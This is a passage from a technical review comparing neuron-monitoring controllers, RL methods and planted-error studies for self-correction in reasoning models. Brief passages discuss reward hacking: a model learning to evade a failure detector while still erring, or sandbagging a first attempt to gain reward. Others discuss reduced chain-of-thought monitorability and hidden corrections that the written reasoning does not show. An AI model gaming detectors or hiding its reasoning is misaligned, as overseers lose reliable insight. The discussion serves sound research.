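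The researchers fine-tune all the weights of each model on the rewritten solutions for one pass through the data. For a question q, a sound opening s, a flawed passage e, a trigger token v, a diagnosis d and the rest of the solution r, training minimises

−log P(s | q) − log P(e | q, s) − log P(d | q, s, e, v) − log P(r | q, s, e, v, d)

The formula has no term for the probability of v, so the model isn't trained to decide when to write a trigger token, whereas the iGSM models learned to emit [BACK] themselves.

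The formula includes a term for e, so the model also learns to reproduce the planted errors and loops. Leaving such passages out made little difference in iGSM, but Dong and colleagues did not test this on their much larger models.

The data also contains no false alarms, which may matter more. Every rewritten solution contains a real failure, and the text after an error trigger always quotes a mistake and explains it. The model never sees an example in which it checks the last few steps, finds them sound and continues, so it has learned only to name an error, even after a false alarm.

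### Inserting the token

The three classifiers run while the model solves a new problem. If the error or loop detector fires, the controller overrides the model's choice of next token with the matching trigger token. The controller inserts only that token, and the model then samples the acknowledgement, diagnosis and correction as usual. The flawed steps stay in the text. The published algorithm sets no limit on the number of insertions.

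The easy-problem detector checks whether the first few steps match the pattern for an easy question. If they do, the controller inserts the sentence "Okay, I have finished thinking," and the model stops reasoning and writes its answer. Dong and colleagues did not train the models to obey this sentence. It works because reasoning models already move on to the answer when their thinking appears complete.

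With the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, accuracy and token use both rose when the controller waited longer before this decision. Deciding after two steps gave 95.9% accuracy and 1,180 tokens per answer. The standard setting of four steps gave 96.3% and 1,318 tokens, and eight steps gave 96.5% and 1,575 tokens.

The researchers also show individual solutions in which the controller inserts a token, the model corrects itself and the activity of the monitored neurons changes. They present these as evidence that the system is explainable and controllable. The record of which detector fired and when is useful to anyone reviewing a solution. The change in neuron activity is weaker evidence, because any new text in the chain would alter the activations.

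### What happens without the detectors

Dong and colleagues removed the detectors one at a time and then all together to find out which parts of the system matter. The table shows accuracy in percent and average tokens per answer on MATH-500 for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Qwen and one on Llama.

| Version | Qwen 32B accuracy | Qwen 32B tokens | Llama 70B accuracy | Llama 70B tokens |
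|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.3 | 2,337 | 94.1 | 2,433 |
| Fine-tuned, no detectors | 93.5 | 2,469 | 94.2 | 2,523 |
| Without error detector | 94.5 | 1,412 | 95.9 | 1,293 |
| Without loop detector | 94.7 | 1,434 | 96.3 | 1,334 |
| Without easy-problem detector | 95.8 | 2,389 | 96.3 | 2,476 |
| Full system | 96.3 | 1,318 | 96.8 | 1,125 |

Fine-tuning alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 93.3% to 93.5%, which is one more problem out of 500. The remaining 2.8 points of improvement, or about 14 problems, appeared only when the controller could insert text. So, at least on this benchmark, training on thousands of corrections by GPT-5 did not by itself make the model much better at mathematics.

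Nearly all the token savings come from the easy-problem detector. Without it, the 32-billion-parameter model generated almost as many tokens as it did with no detectors, but its accuracy fell by only half a point.

The researchers observe that accuracy drops most without the error detector, and they take this as confirmation that errors within a step are the most common failure. Removing this detector did lower accuracy more than removing the loop detector, for both models on both MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But on MATH-500 the two drops differ by one problem for the smaller model and two for the larger. The size of a drop depends on how often the model repairs a failure after the controller flags it, as well as on how common the failure is.

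The full system with the 32-billion-parameter model scores 66.2% on GPQA in the ablation but 62.3% in the main results, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Comparing the original model's score from the main results with the ablation scores would therefore be misleading. Within the ablation, the detectors raised GPQA accuracy from 63.9% to 66.2%. The full system's MATH-500 scores match across the two sets of results.

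These experiments cannot separate the value of detecting a failure from the value of interrupting the model, because removing a detector also removes every insertion it would have caused. The gain of 2.8 points might come from inserting tokens at the right moments, or largely from making the model recheck its work occasionally, regardless of timing, as "Wait" does in *s1*.

Dong and colleagues don't report a simple control that inserts the same trigger tokens equally often, but at random steps. If the full system did much better than this control, the neuron detectors would explain the difference. They also don't report a control that uses a rule based on the text or the token probabilities to choose when to insert the tokens.

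The second control matters because a signal that is easier to measure may be available. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that errors often begin at a few early turning points, after which the reasoning stays coherent but continues in the wrong direction. At these points the entropy of the next-token probabilities briefly spikes, as the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Measuring this requires no selected neurons or trained classifiers. Zhu and colleagues use it to decide where to redirect the model and report more reliable results on several benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown that monitoring NeuReasoner's neurons detects errors that this measure misses.

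The easy-problem detector lacks a similar comparison, for instance with a probe that reads only the prompt.

### Adapting the system to another model

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that NeuReasoner is not yet automatic. Models differ in architecture and number of layers, so the designers have to find the neurons and retrain the classifiers for each one. They say the individual neurons differ but the general patterns carry over, with spikes for errors, periodic activity for loops and a sudden collapse for easy problems. But they report only one set of accuracy and recall figures, without a breakdown by model, so readers cannot check how well the detectors work on each of the six models.

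NeuReasoner describes this part of the work as light, since about 20 labelled chains are enough. The fine-tuning is much heavier because it changes every weight in a model of up to 70 billion parameters. Monitoring also slows generation slightly, which the paper lists as another limitation.

The classifiers may also be less reliable after fine-tuning, because the published algorithm trains them on the original model's neurons but uses them to monitor the fine-tuned model's. One pass of fine-tuning may change these neurons very little, and the gain on MATH-500 suggests that the classifiers still work. However, NeuReasoner does not report their accuracy or recall after fine-tuning.

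## NeuReasoner compared with reinforcement learning

RL already leads models to recheck their work, without any neurons to monitor or tokens to insert. Dong and colleagues object that this behaviour emerges by itself under RL, which makes it hard to predict and control. They compared NeuReasoner with five RL-based methods on the same six models. Four of these models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with RL. The comparison is therefore between adding a detector with trigger tokens to a reasoning model and giving it another round of RL.

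### How group-based RL works

Three of the five methods are Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and two variants of it. For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers. A program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, for example 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

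Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The standard deviation, std, measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the model answers the notebook problem four times and gets the correct answer, 29 euros, only once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the wrong ones. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean.

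Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a correct answer contains "17 × 6 = 108. Wait, 17 × 6 is 102", training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. The reinforcement of the mistake averages out only over many groups, because mistakes appear more often in answers that fail and corrections in answers that succeed.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73, but if two are correct, each has an advantage of only 1. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

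GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model. It stops raising a token's probability once that probability has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%. A separate penalty grows as the model moves further from a fixed reference version.

### What the variants change

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model without reasoning training. The model reached 30% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, although DeepSeek's own RL had brought the same base model to 47%. Dropping the drift penalty and making four other changes raised accuracy to 50%.

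One change raises the limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one round from 20% to 28%. Under the 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. The old rule therefore favoured words the model already preferred, and the model's answers became nearly identical. The second change discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and samples more problems until the batch is full. This change was added last and brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%.

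The third change in DAPO gives all tokens in the batch equal weight. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The fourth change is a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows gradually up to the limit of 20,480, because treating every answer that reaches the limit as a failure punishes sound reasoning for being long.

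Most answers stay below that length, so DAPO does little to discourage ordinary overthinking. An RL method with a length penalty discourages it by giving longer correct answers a lower reward than shorter ones.

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) compares different stopping points within a single chain of thought. The model writes one full chain, and a program cuts it at random points, eight in the experiments. At each cut, the program inserts a fixed phrase telling the model that time is limited and it should answer. The earliest correct answer gets a reward of 1, the next correct one 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Wrong answers get 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation.

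For example, a chain cut at three points might give answers that are wrong, right and right, followed by a correct answer from the full chain. The rewards are 0, 1, 1/2 and 1/4, with a mean of 0.44, so the advantages are −0.44, 0.56, 0.06 and −0.19. Training discourages the full chain even though its answer is correct, because the model could have stopped earlier.

In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter model that Dong and colleagues also used, S-GRPO raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 70.0% to 76.1% and cut token use by 61%. Ordinary RL with GRPO reached 76.0% without shortening the answers, so for this model the new reward saved tokens while accuracy stayed almost the same.

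### RL aimed at correction itself

None of these rewards is specifically for correcting a mistake. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method with such a reward. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction that its solution might contain an error, and answers again without being told whether the first answer was wrong.

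Before training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on its second attempt. It solved 52.6% of competition mathematics problems at first and 41.4% after the instruction. It changed a wrong answer to a correct one on 4.6% of all problems and a correct answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and correct answers. The trained model changed 5.4% of answers from wrong to correct and 3.6% from correct to wrong, a net gain of 1.8 points. When they added pairs in which both answers were correct, the model stopped changing its answers. They also found that fine-tuned models became better at correcting the fixed set of wrong answers in the data but worse at correcting their own mistakes, which differed after training from those in the data.

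SCoRe therefore trains on answers the model has just written. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for improving on the first. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which retrained SCoRe as a baseline, gives the bonus as 10 × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer adds 10 points, spoiling a correct one subtracts 10, and leaving a correct one alone adds nothing. If the bonus also counted towards the first attempt, the model would gain reward by getting that attempt wrong on purpose.

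Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points on the mathematics problems. Of that gain, 11.2 points make up for the original loss described above, so the second attempt is about 4 points better than the first.

Later researchers trained models to correct errors within the solution itself. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) starts with an RL-based stage that teaches preferences between individual steps, and reports more robust self-correction than supervised fine-tuning produces. It also describes SPOC, which alternates between solving and checking within one response, and S3C-MATH, which inserts wrong steps into correct solutions and trains the model to fix them. The S3C-MATH data resembles NeuReasoner's, but the model trained on it has to find the errors without a detector. Other work trains the checking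 skill directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that this training made even small models much better at judging their own solutions.

Some recent methods need only one stage of RL, according to *CoVerRL* (2026). *MM-ReCoder* (2026) extends the approach beyond mathematics, using GRPO to train a model that writes code to reproduce a chart and then corrects that code. Dong and colleagues did not compare NeuReasoner with SCoRe or any of these successors, which are the RL methods closest to it in purpose.

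### The benchmark results

The table shows three of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark that Dong and colleagues tested. AIME25 contains the 30 problems of the 2025 competition, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then average tokens per answer.

| Method | AIME25, Qwen 7B | AIME25, Llama 70B | LiveCodeBench, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.3 / 11,454 | 47.8 / 8,909 | 36.9 / 9,072 |
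| RL with length penalty | 43.3 / 6,255 | 45.6 / 5,967 | 36.2 / 6,293 |
| GRPO | 45.6 / 12,006 | 51.1 / 8,715 | 39.2 / 10,084 |
| S-GRPO | 44.4 / 5,794 | 48.9 / 5,896 | 36.9 / 5,449 |
| DAPO | 46.7 / 12,307 | 53.3 / 9,054 | 40.1 / 11,407 |
| NeuReasoner | 47.8 / 5,446 | 52.2 / 5,907 | 39.0 / 5,311 |

DAPO was the most accurate of the RL methods overall. NeuReasoner scored higher than DAPO in 24 of the 36 combinations, the same in five and lower in seven. Four of the seven losses were by 0.1 points on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems that all the methods mostly solve. The two largest losses, both shown in the table, were on AIME25 with the 70-billion-parameter model and on LiveCodeBench with the 7-billion-parameter model, where plain GRPO also beat NeuReasoner.

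NeuReasoner used fewer tokens than DAPO in every combination, usually by a wide margin. But DAPO's training does little to reward short answers, so S-GRPO is a fairer comparison for token use. On AIME25, NeuReasoner and S-GRPO used similar numbers of tokens with most of the models, and NeuReasoner was more accurate with all six, by 2.2 to 5.6 points. This is the best evidence for NeuReasoner. It suggests that the controller does more than shorten answers, since S-GRPO shortened them about as much but gained less accuracy.

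### How much the AIME scores can show

Dong and colleagues say they averaged each score over five runs. Five runs on the 30 AIME problems make 150 attempts, so every AIME score should be a multiple of 1/150, or 0.67 points. A score of 47.8% is therefore impossible, because the nearest possible values are 47.3% and 48.0%. All the AIME scores are multiples of 1/90, which fits three runs.

NeuReasoner got 43 of 90 attempts right with the 7-billion-parameter model, and DAPO got 42. DAPO led by one attempt with the 70-billion-parameter model. If the attempts were independent, chance would give each score a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Yu and colleagues averaged over 32 runs to reduce this error, and Dai and colleagues averaged over 16.

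Across both years of AIME and all six models combined, NeuReasoner solved the problem in 13 more of 1,080 attempts than DAPO did, a lead of 1.2 percentage points. It led S-GRPO by 36 attempts, or 3.3 points, and was ahead in all 12 comparisons. The attempts repeat the same 60 problems, so they provide less evidence than 1,080 separate problems would. A small accuracy advantage over DAPO remains unproven. The advantage over S-GRPO is more consistent, though it depends on how well each baseline was trained.

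NeuReasoner's two GPQA scores for the 32-billion-parameter model differ by 3.9 points, with no explanation. Its lead over DAPO on that benchmark is only 0.9 points, so the discrepancy is another reason for caution.

### Fewer tokens but more time

With the 7-billion-parameter model, NeuReasoner used 52% fewer tokens than the original on AIME25, but running time rose from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 2 minutes 23 seconds. If time were proportional to token count and monitoring added a few percent, the run should have taken a little over a minute. Running time increased in all 36 combinations, although reported token savings ranged from about 20% to 63%.

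Each of NeuReasoner's 36 times also equals the original model's time multiplied by 1.06, plus 3 seconds, rounded to the nearest second. Separate measurements would normally scatter, and the time that monitoring adds should depend on how many tokens the model writes and how often the controller intervenes. Dong and colleagues describe the figures as running times measured on an A100, a common graphics processor, and call the extra time marginal. They do not explain why the times fit this formula or why shorter answers took longer.

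Until someone repeats the measurement, token counts are the only evidence that NeuReasoner uses less compute, and they are hard to compare between papers. For the same original 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, Dong and colleagues report 442 tokens per answer and Dai and colleagues report 1,833, although both report 92.4% accuracy.

Neither figure includes the work of preparing the model. RL requires many sampled answers. Yu and colleagues, for example, generated 16 answers to each of 512 problems before every round of updates. NeuReasoner needs GPT-5 to rewrite solutions, a round of full fine-tuning, and neuron selection for each model. Dong and colleagues do not compare this preparation work between the two methods. Once trained, however, an RL model runs on ordinary software without a monitor.

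### Unequal help in training

GPT-5, a much stronger model than any of the six, wrote NeuReasoner's corrections and labelled the failures for its detectors. The GRPO variants learned only from their own answers and a check of the final result, without help from a stronger model. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using detectors instead of RL from the effect of GPT-5's help.

In the ablation without detectors, the corrections alone did not raise accuracy much. But they taught the model what to do after a trigger token, so they may account for much of the gain when the controller intervenes. To separate the effect of the corrections from that of the controller, researchers could fine-tune a model on the same GPT-5 corrections and then train it further with DAPO.

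The baselines may have had other disadvantages. Dong and colleagues capped answers at 16,000 tokens, while DAPO trains models to use up to 20,480. The DAPO model averaged 12,307 tokens on AIME25, so the cap probably cut off some of its answers. DAPO was also designed for a base model, which it took from almost 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, whereas a distilled reasoning model has already learned much of what RL would teach it.

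Training data that included programming may also have helped NeuReasoner on LiveCodeBench. The original DAPO and S-GRPO used only mathematics problems, and Dong and colleagues say they kept every baseline's original settings.

RL results also vary between training runs. Yu and colleagues warn that the effects of small changes in data or settings can grow during training and lead to very different outcomes. In tests by Dai and colleagues, GRPO raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 85.8% to 93.6% but lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 93.5% to 84.0%. A comparison that trains each baseline only once cannot show how well that baseline's method usually works.

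### Explainability

Dong and colleagues claim that NeuReasoner is explainable because its detectors connect each failure to particular neurons. This connection would explain a failure only if the neurons helped cause it. Researchers could test this directly by holding the selected neurons at their normal values just before a predicted error and counting how often the error still occurs. As a control, they could do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. If errors became rarer only when the selected neurons were held, those neurons would be part of the cause. If nothing changed, their activity would help predict errors but not explain them.

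The written diagnosis needs to be tested separately. Researchers could plant errors at known positions and count how often the model quotes the right passage. They could also insert the trigger token after correct steps and see whether the model reports an error that isn't there.

The paper contains neither test. Its two case studies, one of an error and one of a loop, cannot show what caused the failures or how often the diagnosis is right.

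A model trained with RL produces no equivalent of NeuReasoner's record of alarms, but it does write a readable chain of thought. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model has to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and calculates 54.75. It then writes that the number must be whole and tries another method. Readers can check that reason, which arguably makes it a better explanation than a spike in selected neurons. But the text may not reveal everything that influenced the model, and it doesn't explain how training produced the habit of rechecking. Yu and colleagues saw almost no rechecking early in training and a clear pattern of it later, and they leave the reasons to future research.

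### Controllability

A trigger token gives control over correction if the model reliably corrects itself when the token appears and seldom does so without it. Suppose a model diagnoses its mistake after 90 of 100 faulty steps when the controller inserts the token, and after 85 of the same 100 steps when it doesn't. The token looks reliable from the first rate alone, but it adds only five diagnoses.

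The effect of a correction on the answer also matters. A good standard is the pair of rates that Kumar and colleagues report for SCoRe, which are the share of problems that go from wrong to right and the share that go from right to wrong. A system that always starts a correction on command would still be harmful if it spoiled more answers than it repaired.

Every trained response to a token opens with a fixed sentence. Dong and colleagues do not report how often this sentence follows a token or how often it appears without one, though both would have been easy to count. They also do not report how often an intervention changes a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. They offer the same two case studies as evidence of controllable correction.

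NeuReasoner's evidence for control over length is stronger, because a designer can make answers longer or shorter by adjusting the easy-problem detector, without retraining the model. In reinforcement learning with a length penalty, the designer sets the strength of the penalty before training, and changing the balance between accuracy and length normally requires another training run.

Correction trained with RL can still be controlled. A SCoRe model makes its second attempt when asked, so the user or a simple program decides when it happens. Unless someone adds a detector, there is none to retrain when the model changes, and no false alarms interrupt sound reasoning. SCoRe also trains the model on its own mistakes. NeuReasoner's training data contains mistakes invented by GPT-5, and in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning on a fixed set of mistakes did not carry over to the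 model's own. NeuReasoner's trigger token may reduce this problem by signalling that something is wrong, but the model still has to find the mistake.

Models trained with GRPO or DAPO are harder to direct because their learned probabilities determine when they recheck, and nobody can set a threshold for rechecking. The objection by Dong and colleagues is fair for these models, though a controller can still add "Wait" or end the thinking early, as it can with any reasoning model.

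### Using both

Detectors can be combined with RL, and S-GRPO already does part of this. During training, a program inserts a stop phrase at random points. Afterwards, the model tends to finish early by itself, so the phrase is not inserted in normal use.

A designer could similarly train NeuReasoner's response to its trigger tokens. The model would solve problems with the detectors running, the controller would insert a token at each alarm, and GRPO would reinforce the attempts that ended correctly. The training would then include the model's own mistakes and also false alarms, which are missing from the GPT-5 data. After a false alarm, the model would get a higher reward for checking the sound step and carrying on than for inventing an error. Ringel and colleagues have shown on a smaller scale that RL can train the effect of an inserted token, although their controller had no failure detector.

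Such a system should base its reward on the final answer, not on the detector. If low failure scores earned the reward, the model could learn to avoid the activity that the detector recognises while still making the mistakes. Similarly, Yu and colleagues score only final answers because models trained against a learned scoring system often find ways to exploit it. Even with a reward for correct answers, training changes the model's neurons, so the designers would have to recheck the detectors afterwards.

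## Planted errors: how reasoning models correct themselves without a detector

A model that corrects itself without a detector leaves no record of alarms, so it is hard to tell when and how it recovers from a mistake. Researchers can plant an error at a known place in the reasoning and follow what happens. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. The models often gave the right final answer even though their written reasoning never corrected the error.

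### A wrong sum at the start of the thinking

GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500. Each opening ends with an arithmetic error and gives no hint of it. A program inserts the opening directly after the marker that starts the thinking, and the reasoning model being tested continues from there. A small checking model then compares both the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer with the known solution.

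In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. The planted text contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model continued with 16 − 6 = 10 and concluded that she earns 20 dollars. After closing its thinking, it wrote out the solution again with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, 18 dollars, without mentioning the earlier 20.

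Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the distilled models corrected the error during their thinking in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 77% of cases, they reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking and then gave the right answer. On MATH-500, this happened in 41% to 58% of cases.

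Qwen3-4B made most of its corrections openly, fixing the error within the thinking in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. It made hidden corrections in another 20.1% of cases on GSM8K. For MATH-500, the paper gives the rate of hidden corrections as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.

### The models' own errors

Hidden correction was much rarer when nobody planted an error. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the 32-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in 5.5% of all cases and still answered correctly in 0.5% of all cases, so it recovered from about 9% of its own wrong conclusions. With planted errors, it recovered from at least 74%.

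Phan and colleagues infer that the models do not use their ability to criticise reasoning unless someone injects an error. A simpler explanation is that the planted errors are in easy sums, in problems the model can usually solve, while its own errors tend to occur in problems it finds hard. A failure detector has to catch the model's own errors, so the high recovery rates on planted errors are weak evidence of how many failures would be left for it to catch.

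### Memory or a second solution

The models might have seen these public problems in training and remembered the answers. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings. Hidden correction remained common, so memorized answers probably don't explain it.

A model might also ignore its thinking and solve the problem again when it writes the answer. Phan and colleagues tried several changes to the set-up. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model answered correctly after wrong thinking.

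| Version | Qwen3 4B | Distilled 8B | Distilled 14B | Distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.1 | 55.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 |
| Rewritten problems | 48.7 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| One "Wait" after the error | 3.0 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Thinking closed right after the error | 80.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| Question hidden | 12.1 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Answer begins "Based on my thinking above," | 12.2 | 31.6 | 55.3 | 62.6 |

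The researchers read the last two rows as evidence that the models aren't solving the problem again, because they still recover when they are given only the flawed thinking or are told to rely on it. But the flawed thinking usually contains the numbers needed for a fresh calculation. In the duck problem, it includes the 16 eggs, the 3 for breakfast and the 4 for baking. A model that adds 3 and 4 again will get 7 without detecting that the 6 was wrong.

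The row with the thinking closed early also fits this explanation. The models did at least as well when they went straight from the error to the answer, so they did not need the rest of the thinking to find the mistake. Qwen3-4B did better this way than in the standard version, where its open and hidden corrections add up to only 62.8%.

Adding "Wait" reduced hidden corrections on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the models making more corrections openly. In the duck problem, however, the model wrote that something didn't seem right, then repeated that the owner uses six eggs and confirmed the 20 dollars. It gave the correct 18 only in the final answer.

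### What the hidden states show

To look for an internal sign of correction, Phan and colleagues ran 1,000 GSM8K training problems with and without a planted error. They kept pairs in which both final answers were correct but only the planted run had wrong thinking. For each run, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the final answer. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of at least 0.996 for every model on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

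That result could mean only that the hidden states differ when the preceding text contains an error. To check, the researchers applied the probe to runs with planted errors that ended in a wrong answer. It classed 64% to 68% of them as recovered, compared with at least 98% of the runs that did recover. They consider the lower figure close to chance (50%) and conclude that the probe detects recovery. But a probe that responded only to recovery would class very few of the failed runs as recovered, so this one evidently responds largely to the planted error itself.

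A second probe gives better evidence. The researchers trained it only on planted runs, to distinguish those that recovered from those that did not. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K and between 0.86 and 0.96 on MATH-500, so the hidden states differ between the two groups.

However, both probes read the finished answer. By then the model has written 7 where its thinking had 6, and the probes may be detecting a contradiction that any reader could see. These measurements can't show that the model detected the error during the thinking, and they come too late for a controller that has to decide whether to interrupt.

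### Turning correction up and down

The researchers then used the difference between the two kinds of run for activation steering. Their "critique vector" v is the average, over the paired runs, of the hidden state with a planted error minus the hidden state without one. During generation, they replace each hidden state h at one chosen layer by

h′ = h + α v

A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative α less so. To interpret v, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to turn hidden states into token scores. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring tokens included "Wait", "but" and "however". For Qwen3-4B, they included "wrongly" and "Nope". These words come from later layers than the ones they steered, so the words only roughly indicate what the steering does.

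One test used ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. With α = 1, the four models were 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate at locating errors or confirming that there were none. With α = −1, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 4.2 points. The effects were in the same directions on a second set, BIG-Bench Mistake. Steering with the model's input vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The researchers do not report a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would show whether the direction of v matters.

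In one example, a man earns 30 dollars a day and works for an entire week, but the solution being checked counts only five days. The 32-billion-parameter model missed the error without steering, but with α = 1 it flagged it, noting that a week has seven days. For Qwen3-4B, however, positive steering sometimes lowered accuracy on solutions that contained no error.

Steering had a larger effect on recovery from planted errors. Qwen3-4B answered 77% of the GSM8K problems correctly without steering, nearly 90% with α = 1 and slightly over 50% with α = −1. Positive steering also added to the benefit of inserting "Wait".

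The results on ordinary problems are much weaker. Phan and colleagues describe consistent gains across four benchmarks, but α = 1 raised accuracy in only seven of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two. Each gain on the AIME competitions is one or two problems out of 30. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9%, but Phan and colleagues elsewhere report 96% for the same model and benchmark without steering, and do not explain the difference.

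Increasing α doesn't necessarily help either. A v derived from the harder MATH problems raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two difficult parts of ProcessBench by 5.2 points at α = 0.4 but by only 1.7 points at α = 1. At α = −1, accuracy fell by 20.2 points, so suppressing criticism is apparently much easier than improving it.

### Errors planted later in the solution

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that the model had got right and changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has no special training for long reasoning. When a number was changed, the model gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, but in 64.5% on harder arithmetic with many steps. Recovery from a planted error depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem, which supports the simpler explanation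 for the gap between planted and natural errors. Early changes also did more damage than late ones.

It is harder to say how often the model corrected itself openly. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the successful runs into silent and explicit corrections. The silent share ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the sorting instructions. Two human annotators also found that the labels used for the main results counted too many corrections as explicit.

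Probes on Gemma's hidden states predicted above chance whether the model would follow the error, but steering along the probe's direction did no better than steering along random directions. Steering with a combination of eight directions at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 runs that had followed the error. Phan and colleagues had more success with steering, but they used reasoning models and a different kind of vector, and they measured average accuracy instead of changes to individual runs.

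### Distilled models and RL-trained models

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It followed planted errors less often than Gemma on two of three benchmarks, which they attribute to RL. This attribution is wrong as it stands. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with RL, but according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the smaller distilled models received only SFT, on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with the larger model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction.

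The training method makes a large difference. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with RL scored 47%.

Qwen3-4B did not go through the full RL training of its family's largest models either. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the smaller models to match a stronger model's token probabilities. All four models that Phan and colleagues tested are therefore distilled. Yuan and colleagues also list a DeepSeek-R1 result under RL-trained models, but how to interpret it depends on whether they used the original or a distilled version.

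The distilled models may well have inherited their ways of correcting errors from a teacher trained with RL. But imitation could teach them the wording of corrections better than the ability to correct errors, and these experiments can't distinguish the two. A fairer test would give the same planted errors to the distilled 32-billion-parameter model and the one Yu and colleagues trained with DAPO, since both started from Qwen2.5-32B. This problem affects the comparison between NeuReasoner and RL less, because Dong and colleagues applied RL to their distilled models.

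### What this means for explaining and controlling correction

Dong and colleagues argue that correction learned through RL is hard to predict and control. Some of this correction is visible in the model's text. During the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model trained without SFT, DeepSeek saw that the model suddenly began using "wait" more often when it reconsidered its reasoning.

Hidden corrections are partly visible too. The thinking ends with 20 dollars and the answer is 18, so ordinary software could flag the mismatch without reading hidden states. On problems without planted errors, the two results disagreed in at most 2.6% of cases for any of the four models, so there would be few flags to review. The text does not explain the change, and the hidden states do not yet explain it either. The largest models' reasoning may reveal less to readers. OpenAI's *Safety overview*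 (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Designers can adjust how much distilled models correct themselves, without retraining them, by changing α or inserting "Wait". These experiments do not show that the same vector works in a model trained directly with RL. The control is also crude because Phan and colleagues add the vector at every step, whether or not the reasoning is sound, which they suggest may cause needless revisions of correct work. A detector could restrict the steering to steps that look wrong, but it would have to identify them while the model is still reasoning.

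## Probes that stop the reasoning or ask for a second attempt

A controller doesn't need a steering vector or trained trigger token if it only has to decide whether the model should continue. It can end the reasoning when the model has probably reached the right answer, or when the model will probably fail anyway. It can also wait for a complete answer and prompt the model for another if the first looks wrong. Each decision requires a prediction about the answer, but the controller doesn't have to identify which step went wrong.

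### Ending the reasoning at a probably correct answer

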